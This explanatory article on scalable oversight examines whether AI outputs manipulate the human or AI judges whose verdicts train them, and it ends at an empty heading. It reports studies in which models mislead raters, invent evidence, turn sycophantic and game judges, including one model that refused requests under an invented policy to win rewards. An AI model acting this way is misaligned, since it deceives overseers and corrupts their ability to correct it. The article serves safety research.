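# Does the AI shape the human verdict? Independence assumptions in debate, amplification and reward modeling

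## Human verdicts as training signals in four oversight proposals

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people find hard to check. Its best-known proposals are reward modeling, recursive reward modeling, amplification and debate. All four use a person's judgment to train the AI. The person rates an output, picks a winner or composes an answer, and training moves the AI towards whatever the person endorsed. But the person has to read what the AI produces, which can change their judgment for good or bad reasons. Whether such training works depends partly on how much of that influence a proposal can withstand.

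### Why developers train on human judgment

Every machine learning system needs a training signal, which OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes as a way to evaluate how well the system is doing. In Go, a computer can supply the signal by counting the score. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) points out that most useful tasks have no such automatic check. Developers therefore turn to people, who can demonstrate the task or judge the AI's attempts at it. The *verdict* is the recorded judgment, which can be a rating, a preference between two outputs, an answer or a choice of winner. The *overseer* is the person who gives it, whom papers on debate call a judge and papers on reward modeling call a rater or annotator.

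The standard method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect human evaluations of a set of outputs, train a second model, called the *reward model*, to imitate those evaluations, and then optimize the AI against the reward model's scores (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*). They use a reward model because reinforcement learning takes far more attempts than people could score one by one.

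How well human verdicts work as a training signal depends on the task. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) orders tasks by difficulty. A person can label a photograph, so an AI can learn to do it by imitation. Few people could steer a robot through a backflip, but an AI can learn to do one from ratings because anyone can recognize a good backflip. On harder tasks, recognition fails too, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. Christiano and colleagues describe some tasks as "beyond human scale", including economic policy and the security of a large computer network. An overseer could judge an economic policy by waiting several years and looking at growth, but an AI learns very slowly from feedback that arrives so late.

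Difficult tasks are less of a problem when overseers' errors are random, because random errors tend to cancel out over many verdicts. If the verdicts are systematically flawed, training on them teaches the model the same flaws. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) focuses on tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Some tasks without clear criteria are still easy to judge, such as whether an image contains a bus.

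### A flood defence plan and four ways to judge it

Suppose a city asks an AI system for a flood defence plan that specifies which embankments to raise, where to put pumping stations and which fields to let flood. A city official with no engineering training has to judge the plan by next week. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists features that make an outcome hard for a person to evaluate, and the plan has at least three of them. It is technical, its parts interact, and its effects are delayed, since the storm that would test it may not come for thirty years.

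Under *reward modeling*, officials compare many pairs of plans and say which they prefer. A reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the planning AI learns to produce plans that the reward model predicts they will prefer. Leike and colleagues base the approach on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. If this holds, people can train an AI to do things they could not do themselves.

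*Recursive reward modeling* keeps that loop and adds AI assistants to help the overseer. Developers first use reward modeling to train these assistants for narrower jobs, such as checking the drainage calculations or summarizing the costs. The official reads their reports before rating the plan. The planning AI may then help judge a larger task, and the process repeats.

*Amplification* starts with a question, such as which defences the city should build. The official breaks it into smaller questions (how high could the river rise, what would each embankment cost, how well would the pumps work if a wall failed), asks copies of the current AI to answer them, and combines the replies into an answer. Developers then train the AI to give that combined answer directly, which is called distillation, and repeat the process with the improved AI. The human verdict is the answer the official assembled,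 and the official may never rate a plan.

In *debate*, two AI systems argue in front of the official, who decides which gave the most true and useful information. One proposes higher embankments. The other proposes restoring a marsh upstream, which would cost less. The first replies that the city does not own the marsh, and the second answers that the owner has already agreed to sell. Each system is trained to win, and the method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

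### What can change the official's mind

Suppose the official rejected the AI's first plan and approves the second. The AI may have improved the plan, for example by moving a pumping station out of a hollow where it would have flooded. Or the plan may be the same, but the AI has attached the city's records of past river levels, so the official sees for the first time why the expensive embankment is necessary. In that case the AI has changed the verdict by supplying relevant evidence, and the new verdict is probably better.

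The change could also come from presentation. The second version might open with an attractive map of the protected center that omits the streets where the new walls would push the water. It might promise safety in a once-in-a-century storm but calculate that storm from forty-year-old rainfall figures. The official then approves it based on a false picture. Influence that bypasses or exploits the overseer's reasoning instead of offering evidence is *manipulation*.

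Finally, the AI might change how the official weighs the facts without changing what the official believes the facts are. Over several drafts, it could keep describing the poor district by the river as a cost and the business district as the city's future, until an official who began by counting every home equally no longer does. The AI has then shifted the official's *standard*, meaning the values and rules of reasoning that turn evidence into a verdict. This is harder to classify than deception, because people sometimes revise their values for good reasons after hearing an argument. But a standard that the AI has shifted can hardly serve as an outside check on the AI.

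In each of these cases the training data contain the same entry: approved.

AI help may mislead human raters even when nobody intends it to. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items relevant to AI oversight, some with AI help and some without. One form of help showed raters three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale, and hid the model's confidence. Panels of three raters with this help were about as accurate overall as unaided panels, at 61.7 percent against 62.5. But on the items that the AI alone got wrong, where an independent human opinion matters most, accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent. With a second form of help, in which an AI split the task into parts and filled in most of them, overall accuracy rose slightly to 64.5 percent, but accuracy on the AI's errors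 still fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. The comparison was observational, so the help may not account for all of the drop in either case.

### What repeated training does with a verdict

A misleading plan that fools a city official once leaves the city with one bad plan, but training repeats the exercise many times and strengthens whatever came before a high reward, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. When an AI can raise its reward by changing the verdict through means other than better work, training creates an *incentive to influence*. Christiano and colleagues raised a version of this concern in 2018, writing that user satisfaction may be a fair proxy for long-term benefit to society, but that an AI that maximizes it might keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

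In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used a deliberately simple setting in which a small language model prosecuted historical criminal trials from London's Old Bailey before another AI acting as juror. Each trial had a fixed list of evidence. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor was rewarded only for raising the juror's stated probability of conviction. When that probability started at 10 percent, 100 training steps increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points, and invented claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. Misrepresentation and false information were among the tactics most strongly associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, but logical argument was also associated with larger shifts. The reward did not distinguish between these tactics, so training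 could favor whichever was easiest to find.

That experiment rewarded persuasion and used an AI as its audience, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary training has the same effect. Wen and colleagues came closer to ordinary training by using a common form of RLHF. They then asked people to check the models' answers, allowing three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten for a computer program. Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, while correctness barely changed. People also became worse at catching errors. When the reward came from a model of general chatbot preferences, they accepted 70.2 percent of wrong answers about the passage, up from 46.7 percent; for programs, acceptance of wrong ones rose by 18 points. The trained models cherry-picked or invented supporting quotations, and wrote faulty programs that passed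 the simple tests people tended to try. The models were small by current standards, and the checkers were in a hurry, which probably made them easier to fool. But hurried checking is common in practice, and the researchers had not tried to train misleading models.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that when AI systems produce research and people review it, optimizing for approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. In the flood plan example, an official can spot a budget that does not add up, so training soon removes such budgets, but mistaken assumptions about the soil under an embankment go unpenalized and remain. A rising approval rate may then mean that the plans are improving or that their faults have shifted to ones the official cannot see, and the city cannot tell which from the approval rate alone.

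### AI judges and the people behind them

By 2026 an AI judge often does the scoring that a human rater used to do. One reason, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, is that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), far too much for a person to judge quickly. The AI judge commonly uses a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that the rubric divides quality into explicit criteria, the judge assesses each one, and the training software combines the results into a reward. For the flood plan, the criteria might include whether it states the rainfall it assumes and how many homes it protects. The technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), on an openly released model, describes both a rubric-based judge for research reports and a reward model that compares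 answers to open-ended tasks with a fixed reference.

People are less directly involved in the process, but they are still part of it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to design the rules, audit the results and revise the procedure. Human preferences also remain in the data. Anthropic says in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find human judgments at every stage, from curating data to overseeing deployed systems, and Shi and colleagues write that oversight today still "bottoms out in human judgement". An official who no longer reads each plan may still write the rubric, and may rewrite it after an audit in which the AI's plans looked convincing. The AI then influences the official later and less often, but that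 influence affects the score of every plan judged by the new rubric.

A model in training can also influence an AI judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained a small model against AI judges. The model learned to refuse the user's request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add an assessment praising its own refusal. On a public benchmark of creative writing, scored by a different and stronger AI judge, these responses beat a baseline model from Google about 90 percent of the time. A human reader would have recognized the trick immediately. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report a similar problem in training on mathematics problems, where the judge's rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. Adding an AI opponent to criticize each solution reduced the problem.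 They suspect that strong optimization will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it.

The four proposals differ in detail, but broadly each has two requirements. The AI may change what the overseer knows but not the standard the overseer judges by, and the overseer's remaining mistakes must not be concentrated in the outputs that training favors. None of the proposals requires verdicts free of AI influence. Such a requirement would not help, because an overseer who learned nothing from the assistants, the sub-answers or the debaters would be no better able to judge than before.

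## What it means for a verdict to be independent of the AI

A verdict can be independent of an AI in several ways. The AI's output may never have reached the overseer, or it may have informed the overseer without changing their values. The AI may have had nothing to gain from changing the overseer's mind. Or the overseer may make mistakes, but training does not steer the AI towards them. Causal influence diagrams help distinguish these assumptions by showing what affects what and which variables determine an AI's reward.

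### How to read a causal influence diagram

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar et al., 2019) presents causal influence diagrams of several safety proposals, including reward modeling, amplification and debate. Every variable is a node. A square marks a *decision node*, something the AI chooses, such as the text of a flood defence plan. A diamond marks a *utility node*, the reward. The remaining variables are *chance nodes*, such as the height of the river, the official's beliefs and the verdict. An arrow into a decision node, usually dotted, means that the AI can see the variable at the arrow's start when it chooses. Any other arrow means that the variable at its start causally affects the one at its end.

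A missing arrow in a diagram is a stronger claim than an arrow that is present. According to Everitt and colleagues, a directed path (a chain of arrows that all point forward) should run from X to Y if and only if someone could change Y by stepping in and changing X. Drawing no path from the plan to last year's rainfall therefore means that no rewriting of the plan would alter that rainfall, which is obviously true. Drawing no path from the plan to the official's values means that no rewriting would alter those values, which could easily be false. An arrow that is present shows neither how large an effect is nor whether it is positive or negative, so the arrow from the plan to the verdict looks the same whether the plan persuades with river records or with a misleading map.

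To tell these apart, a designer has to split the nodes, and Everitt and colleagues let the modeler choose how finely. In a useful diagram for the flood plan, the plan affects the official's beliefs, those beliefs and the official's standard affect the verdict, and the verdict determines the reward. The diagram simplifies by treating the AI as an agent that picks whatever earns the most reward, so it is little help in understanding mistakes that come from limited ability.

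### A label fixed in advance and a prediction that makes itself true

In supervised learning, developers train a system on questions whose answers they already have. For example, a volunteer labels a photograph "bus", and the system later guesses what the photograph shows. The label depends on the photograph, and the reward depends on both the label and the system's answer. The answer cannot affect the label, so the system can earn reward only by matching the existing label.

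Everitt and colleagues contrast this with a system that predicts stock prices online, where the label is the later price. Suppose the system predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If enough people trust the prediction, the company may quickly go bankrupt, making the prediction accurate and earning the system full reward. This diagram differs from the photograph's only by an arrow from the answer to the state of the world that supplies the label. A record of accuracy cannot show whether that arrow is present, because a forecaster that foresees bankruptcies and one that causes them could both be right every time.

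An AI's estimate can shape the human verdict it is judged against. If an AI estimates that repairing a pumping station will cost four million and an unsure official then records four million as the label, the two figures match partly because the official relied on the AI.

### Four assumptions about the verdict

The strictest assumption is an *independent label*, which requires that the AI's output not affect the verdict in any way. Suppose city staff see an AI's draft figures while estimating repair costs for a random sample of buildings, and developers then train a new model to imitate the staff. The drafts shift the staff's estimates towards the AI's figures. Only the independence of the label fails here, because the staff's idea of what counts as a repair cost does not change, the drafting system is not rewarded for influencing them, and nobody searches for buildings they would misjudge.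 The new model still learns the drafts' mistakes, and close agreement between staff and AI looks like confirmation even though the drafts partly caused it.

An independent label would guarantee two of the other assumptions. If the AI's output cannot affect the verdict, it cannot affect it by changing the overseer's standard, and the AI gains nothing by influencing the overseer. But an overseer who is supposed to learn from the AI cannot give fully independent labels. A proposal that gives up independent labels has to secure the remaining assumptions separately.

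Under a *fixed standard*, the AI's output can affect the overseer's beliefs but cannot, directly or indirectly, affect the standard the overseer applies. Suppose the city trains its planning AI against a frozen model of the official's preferences from last year and asks the official to audit the plans each month. The audits do not affect the AI's reward, so training gives it no incentive to win the official over. But every plan states its losses in money, and after a year of reading them the official gives less weight to losses that have no price. The official now audits the plans against a standard that the plans helped to set. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that existing alignment methods assume preferences do not change, and can therefore reward AI systems for shifting them in ways people may not want. It compares eight definitions of alignment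 that allow for change, and finds that each either errs towards unwanted influence or makes the AI too cautious.

*No incentive to influence* is an assumption about the reward. It requires that no path in the diagram run from the output to the reward through, for example, the official's misplaced trust or fatigue. The assumption can fail before anything visibly goes wrong. Early in training, an AI rewarded for approval may not yet have learned that a confident tone wins approval for weak plans. The official's standard is intact and the verdicts are still sound, but the incentive already exists, and further training could teach the AI to act on it.

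*Unselected errors* means that the overseer's mistakes are not concentrated in the cases that training leads the AI to produce. The influence to check for here runs in the opposite direction, from the overseer's blind spots to the AI's output. Training on approval tends to create this influence because it rewards outputs whose flaws the overseer misses.

This assumption can fail even when the AI has no influence on anyone. Imagine an archive of 100 old embankment designs that an inspector marked as safe, five of them wrongly. The AI earns reward for choosing the cheapest design marked safe, and the five unsafe designs are the cheapest because they leave out the drainage. The inspector marked the designs decades ago, so the marks are independent of the AI and the standard is fixed. The AI still chooses an unsafe design for the city to build, even though 95 percent of the marks are correct.

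### Influence without an incentive to use it

The audit example separates whether an AI changes the overseer from whether training rewards it for doing so. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) illustrates this distinction with a lecturer who wants good test results and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, and attendance affects the results, so the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance. Student illness also affects the results, but the lecturer cannot change it. An agent has an incentive to control a variable only if the agent can affect the variable and the variable affects the agent's reward.

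Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make this exact with what they call an *instrumental control incentive*. Let U be the reward, X a variable, and X_d the value X would have taken if the agent had made decision d. The agent has the incentive if, given what it observes and under every best policy, the expected reward changes when X alone takes the value X_d:

E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

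Suppose a confident tone makes the official more trusting and raises the chance of approval from 50 to 80 percent, so the AI's best policy is to write confidently. Now suppose we keep the confident text but reset the official's trust to the level a plain tone would have produced. If approval falls back to 50 percent, the AI has an incentive to control the official's trust. If the reward came from a program that checks the plan's arithmetic, resetting the official's trust would not change the reward. A confident tone that the AI had picked up from human writing would still sway the official, but the AI would have no incentive to sway them.

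The paper proves that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive over X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the reward. Influence requires only a path from the decision to X. The paper's example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts change users' opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system may have reason to make users more emotional if that makes their clicks easier to predict. Designers could instead reward it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from users' original opinions. The posts would still change users' opinions, but those changes would no longer affect the reward.

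This test is hard for oversight to pass. Whenever the AI informs the overseer and the overseer's verdict sets the reward, a path runs from the AI through the overseer's beliefs to the reward, so the diagram allows an incentive to control those beliefs. That incentive might lead the AI to explain the river records clearly or to hide them. As the 2021 paper acknowledges, a diagram shows only which incentives a set-up allows, not how their strengths compare.

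Removing an AI's incentive to influence something makes the AI safe only if the influence it still has is harmless. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call something manipulable if deliberate action can easily damage it, and stable if ordinary side effects leave it unharmed. A puzzle box is both, since pressure in the right places opens it, but someone could use it as a mallet without opening it. They tested the distinction in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive to change users' preferences slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The simulation had drift built into it, so it can't show how stable real people are. It does show that an AI can change the official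 without having a reason to.

Carey and colleagues also warn that an AI with no incentive to change the official's values may still have an incentive to change a proxy closely tied to them, such as which newspapers the official reads, and that this may change the values too.

### How a search finds the judge's mistakes

A low error rate offers little protection once an AI can try many answers. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5 percent of bad answers, and an AI submits 100 bad answers. Assume also that the judge's mistakes are independent of one another, so that missing the flaw in one answer makes a miss on the next no more likely. The judge rejects each bad answer with probability 0.95 and rejects all of them with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. The chance that at least one gets through is

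1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4 percent.

With fourteen attempts, the AI has a better than even chance of getting a bad answer accepted. If the judge improves and accepts only 1 percent of bad answers, the chance over 100 attempts drops to 63 percent, but it rises back above 99 percent over 500 attempts.

The share of approved answers that are bad depends on how common good answers are. Suppose the judge accepts 95 percent of good answers and 5 percent of bad ones. If one answer in ten is good, then of every 1,000 answers the judge accepts 95 good ones and 45 bad ones, so about a third of the approved answers are bad. If only one in a hundred is good, as might happen on a very hard task, about 84 percent of the approved answers are bad, even though the judge is equally careful. Training then reinforces the approved answers, so on tasks that hard it would mostly reinforce mistakes.

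The AI's chance of fooling the judge depends heavily on whether the judge's errors are independent. If the 100 answers are near copies of one flawed plan, a judge who sees through one will see through them all, and the AI's chance stays close to 5 percent. But training produces more of whatever won approval before, so it may need far fewer attempts than the calculation suggests. Once training rewards a type of flaw that the judge misses, most of the AI's bad answers may come to share that flaw. The judge's error rate on them could then climb from 5 percent towards 100, even though a test on an ordinary sample of answers would still show 5 percent.

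Selection and influence can also work together. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) discuss why language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong. They suggest that human labelers may have approved incorrect answers because those answers sounded authoritative. If so, training would have selected for a style that made labelers err more often.

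### Where evidence ends and manipulation begins

An overseer may learn from the AI but should not be manipulated by it, and researchers disagree about what counts as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition might include, though none easily settles the question: an incentive to influence people, intent, covertness and harm. They argue that an incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient, since an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance and a trained one might never act on its incentive. Researchers have no agreed way to measure an AI's intent. To judge harm, someone has to decide which changes in a person are bad. Counting all deliberate influence as manipulation would avoid that decision, but a tutoring program that orders mathematics exercises to help students learn more would then count as manipulative.

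Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, because a person who knows about an influence and accepts it has been persuaded. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behavior in language models, includes covertness in its definition of manipulation. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that people commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, even though these are hard to miss. It describes rival accounts on which manipulation is a kind of trickery or a kind of pressure, and others on which no strict definition is possible.

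The definition of manipulation affects what a safety test measures. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define it by its process, as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. On this view, an attempt does harm even if it fails. They contrast this with Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats a significant shift in opinion as a sign of "successful persuasion and manipulation". By that measure, an AI that corrected the official's mistaken belief about the river could count as a successful manipulator. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion contentious in practice.

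Definitions of manipulation that require intent are hard to apply to trained systems. The encyclopedia gives the example of a hypothetical algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps those that increase a target behavior. It might settle on tactics that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, though it has no human-like intent. The entry also includes an account from the philosopher Michael Klenk that fits this case better, defining manipulation as influence exerted without regard for whether the method reveals reasons to the person. A reward based only on approval has this character, since it is the same whether the approval was won by reasons or by other means.

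True statements can also mislead. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps a friend off a plane by describing real, recent crashes. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) examines a subtler case, in which a speaker argues honestly for a conclusion they believe but deliberately omits a true fact because it might lead the listener to the wrong view. Breakey calls this rational manipulation if the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Jurors are not manipulated in this sense, because they know that lawyers present one side. By the same reasoning, a debater who lists only the embankments that failed does not manipulate an official who expects a one-sided case, but an assistant that the official believes is neutral would manipulate the official by giving the same list. Expecting the omission makes it fair, but for the verdict to be sound,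 the official still has to learn about the embankments that held, from an opponent or another source.

Some framing is unavoidable. A plan that protects nine homes in ten also leaves one in ten to flood, and the AI has to put one of these facts first. The encyclopedia reports evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when it is described by its survival rate than by its death rate. It also argues that unavoidable framing isn't always innocent, using the example of a passenger on a crowded train who takes advantage of the jostling to push a rival for a job out of the door. Training on approval is more like that push than like ordinary jostling, because it favors whichever framing wins approval.

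The hardest case is a moral argument that changes the overseer's values for the better. Suppose the AI asks the official to imagine living in the poor district by the river, and the official stops treating those homes as expendable. The appeal works through feeling, but so does the Golden Rule, and according to the encyclopedia it is hard to believe that all such appeals are manipulative. The official may always have believed that every home should count equally and failed to notice that the plan ignored this. In that case, the AI corrected a belief and did not change the official's standard. Carroll and colleagues warn that the boundary between a person's beliefs and preferences may not be clean, so two careful designers could draw this diagram differently.

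If the official's values really did change, the standard did not stay fixed, even though nobody manipulated anyone. A designer might want to rule out even good changes, because the official would judge a change by the values it had produced and would probably approve of it whether it was good or bad. The city could still let the official reconsider those values between rounds of training, in discussion with residents and colleagues, and then hold the revised standard fixed while the AI trains against it.

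## Reward modeling: feedback read as data about a fixed preference

Reward modeling treats an official's choices between flood plans as measurements of what the official wants. This works well if the choices depend only on the merits of the plans and on a fixed preference. But the AI writes the plans, and over many rounds of training its writing could affect how officials see those merits and what they prefer.

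### How comparisons become a reward

The loop begins with the AI's draft plans and the officials' choices between them. Developers usually fit the reward model to these choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in score into a probability of winning. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the standard form for a request x and two responses y and y′:

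P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the reward model's score for a plan. Two plans with equal scores each win half the time, a plan that leads by one point wins 73 percent of the time, and a plan that leads by three wins 95 percent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The choices determine only the differences between scores, because adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities.

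Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually also penalize the AI for moving far from its original behavior. In the ideal case that Shapira and colleagues analyze, the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores.

The AI's new drafts then go back to the officials, whose choices update the reward model. Leike and colleagues recommend running both processes together, because an AI tends to exploit a reward model that has stopped learning. They reproduce a result from Atari games in which an agent trained against a frozen reward model. The reward model's estimate of the agent's performance kept rising while the agent's actual score plummeted. A person giving fresh feedback can notice the exploit and correct it, unless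 it also fools them.

### Why ratings alone cannot separate quality from persuasion

Suppose plan A has a quality of 6 and plan B a quality of 5 on the formula's scale. If officials responded only to quality, B would win σ(5 − 6), or 27 percent, of its comparisons with A. Now suppose B includes an attractive map that omits the streets where the new walls would push the water. The map gives B a persuasive pull of 2, while A has none. B then wins σ((5 + 2) − (6 + 0)) = σ(1), or 73 percent. The reward model is trained only on wins and losses, so it scores B one point above A, just as it would if B were a plainly presented plan of quality 7.

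More ratings would measure that one-point lead more precisely but wouldn't show that the map produced it. To find out, developers could ask officials to compare B with a copy of B that lacks the map. The version with the map would win σ(2), or 88 percent, of the time. But someone would first have to know that the map adds nothing of value, which is harder to establish when the persuasion consists of, say, a false claim about the soil that no official can check.

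Training then magnifies the error. If the AI at first writes plans like A and plans like B equally often, the share of plans like B rises to 73 percent at β = 1 and 95 percent at β = 3. Even if only 1 percent of the original plans were like B, their share would reach 60 percent at β = 5.

Shapira and colleagues use this mathematics to explain *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to affirm a user's stated or implied belief even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgment. Suppose an official writes, wrongly, that the river has never risen above four meters. Some of the AI's possible responses agree and others correct the mistake. The researchers prove that training increases agreement with the false belief exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher among the agreeing responses than among the correcting ones. The exponential gives high rewards so much weight that a few agreeing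 responses with very high rewards can be enough to increase agreement, even if the typical correction has a higher reward than the typical agreeing response. Under weak training, agreement increases when the agreeing responses have the higher average reward.

Training amplifies this difference in reward but does not create it. Shapira and colleagues trace it to annotators whose choices favor agreement over correctness. In their experiments, such differences were common and predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall. Their proof also shows that the problem should be small when the original model almost never agrees with a particular falsehood, because training then has almost nothing to amplify.

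### A preference that nothing in the diagram can change

Everitt and colleagues write the loop as two equations. At step i the world is in state S_i and the AI takes action A_i. The feedback D_i and the reward R_i are then

D_i = G(S_1, A_1, …, S_i, A_i; Θ^H)

R_i = M(S_i | D_1, …, D_{i−1})

G is the process by which a person turns what has happened so far into feedback. Θ^H stands for the person's preferences, which the AI cannot observe directly. M is the reward model, trained on all the earlier feedback. In the flood example, the AI's first plan, A_1, affects the official's rating, D_1. That rating trains the reward model, which sets the next reward, R_2. The feedback is therefore not independent of the AI's actions, and because it affects later rewards, the AI may have an incentive to influence it. The equations allow the feedback to be inaccurate, since G can include the official's haste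 or the effect of a misleading map.

Θ^H, by contrast, is a single node with no time index and no incoming arrows. For a reward function that the AI can modify, Everitt and colleagues replace the single unchanging parameter with a separate one for each step, and observe that the AI can then gain reward by influencing the parameter. They do not make the same change for human preferences, so their diagram of reward modeling assumes a fixed standard, probably as a simplification rather than a claim about people.

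Leike and colleagues state two assumptions. The first is that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy". They find this reasonable because most people manage to learn what others intend, and because machine learning handles fuzzy concepts well when it has enough labeled examples. The second, on which they base the whole approach, is that evaluation is often easier than production. They compare this with mathematical problems whose solutions are quick to check but, most experts believe, can be very slow to find. They note an exception for yes-or-no answers, which may be no easier to judge than to produce, though they expect the assumption to hold again if the user also asks for an explanation. An explanation gives the user more to check, but the AI can also use it to persuade the user.

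Both assumptions could fail if the AI influences the person giving feedback, though neither refers to influence. A reward model can learn a person's intentions only if those intentions stay reasonably stable during training. Evaluating work remains easier than producing it only if the AI does not learn to make the flaws in its work hard to see.

Leike and colleagues distinguish *reward gaming*, in which an agent exploits a mistake in the reward model, from *reward tampering*, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. They list the feedback that trains the reward model among the possible targets of tampering. They suggest that a more accurate reward model can fix gaming, whereas tampering may require better protection of the software, hardware and feedback. Their example of tampering is a video game that lets a player execute code from inside the game, and they were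 unsure whether tampering would matter in practice. A persuasive flood plan does not fit either category neatly, because it corrupts the feedback without touching any software, and the official has to read the plan to rate it.

People may also lack a stable preference for the reward model to learn. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes several ways to interpret an annotator's judgment, including as evidence. It finds this view in early RLHF work by Anthropic, which let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped that the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. But a misleading map could push every rater in the same direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the more basic problem that annotators may have no real preference about routine material such as a standard greeting, so their ratings may depend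 on the order of the items or on whatever is on their minds. The paper uses this to explain why identical content in the PRISM dataset received ratings across the entire scale. If the official has no settled view on how much a flooded park matters, the AI's description of the park may supply one.

### When the AI can change the preference

Micah Carroll and four co-authors drop the fixed preference in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They extend the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step for reward. In their version, the person has a cognitive state θ_t at each step, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate the AI: preferences, beliefs, emotions. The AI's action a_t can change this state as well as the state of the world, s_t. The transition rule

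T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

gives the probability of each possible next pair. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same action can be good according to one state and bad according to another. Before designers can say which behavior is best, they have to choose whose evaluation counts.

The paper illustrates the choice with a man called Bob, whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates exposure at −100. If the AI exposes him anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates further exposure at +100. Suppose doing nothing scores zero. An AI that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them loses 100 once and then gains 100 at every later step, so converting him scores higher than doing nothing by the third step. If only Bob's final view counts, converting him scores higher immediately. The paper compares standard RLHF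 to this case, because annotators judge a response after reading it, when it has already had any effect on them.

Using Bob's original view would protect him here, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI would work to keep him one, even if he began to have doubts. Asking him for new ratings might not help, since he would probably ask for more of the same. Following someone's original view can also change them in ways they come to regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his AI encourages him into a life he then hates.

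A stricter rule would allow the AI to act only if every version of the person that could result considers its behavior at least as good as doing nothing. In Bob's case, the AI could then only do nothing. The mathematics also can't determine which Bob is right, because the same numbers could describe a patient who dreads therapy and is later grateful for it. Many people would want the AI to persuade that patient.

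Because θ covers beliefs as well as values, this model does not distinguish a rater who has been misled about one answer from a rater whose standard has changed. Suppose the official approves the plan with the incomplete map, and a colleague then points out the missing streets. If the official withdraws the approval, the map had misled them and their standard was intact. If the official looks at the streets and still approves, because months of reading the AI's plans have taught them to count those homes for less, their standard has changed. In Everitt and colleagues' equations, the misleading map acts through G, but the change in values would need an arrow into Θ^H. The difference matters for oversight because better information can correct the misled official's verdict but would not restore the other official's earlier standard, and new ratings from that second official would teach the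 reward model the new values.

### Raters who accept wrong answers

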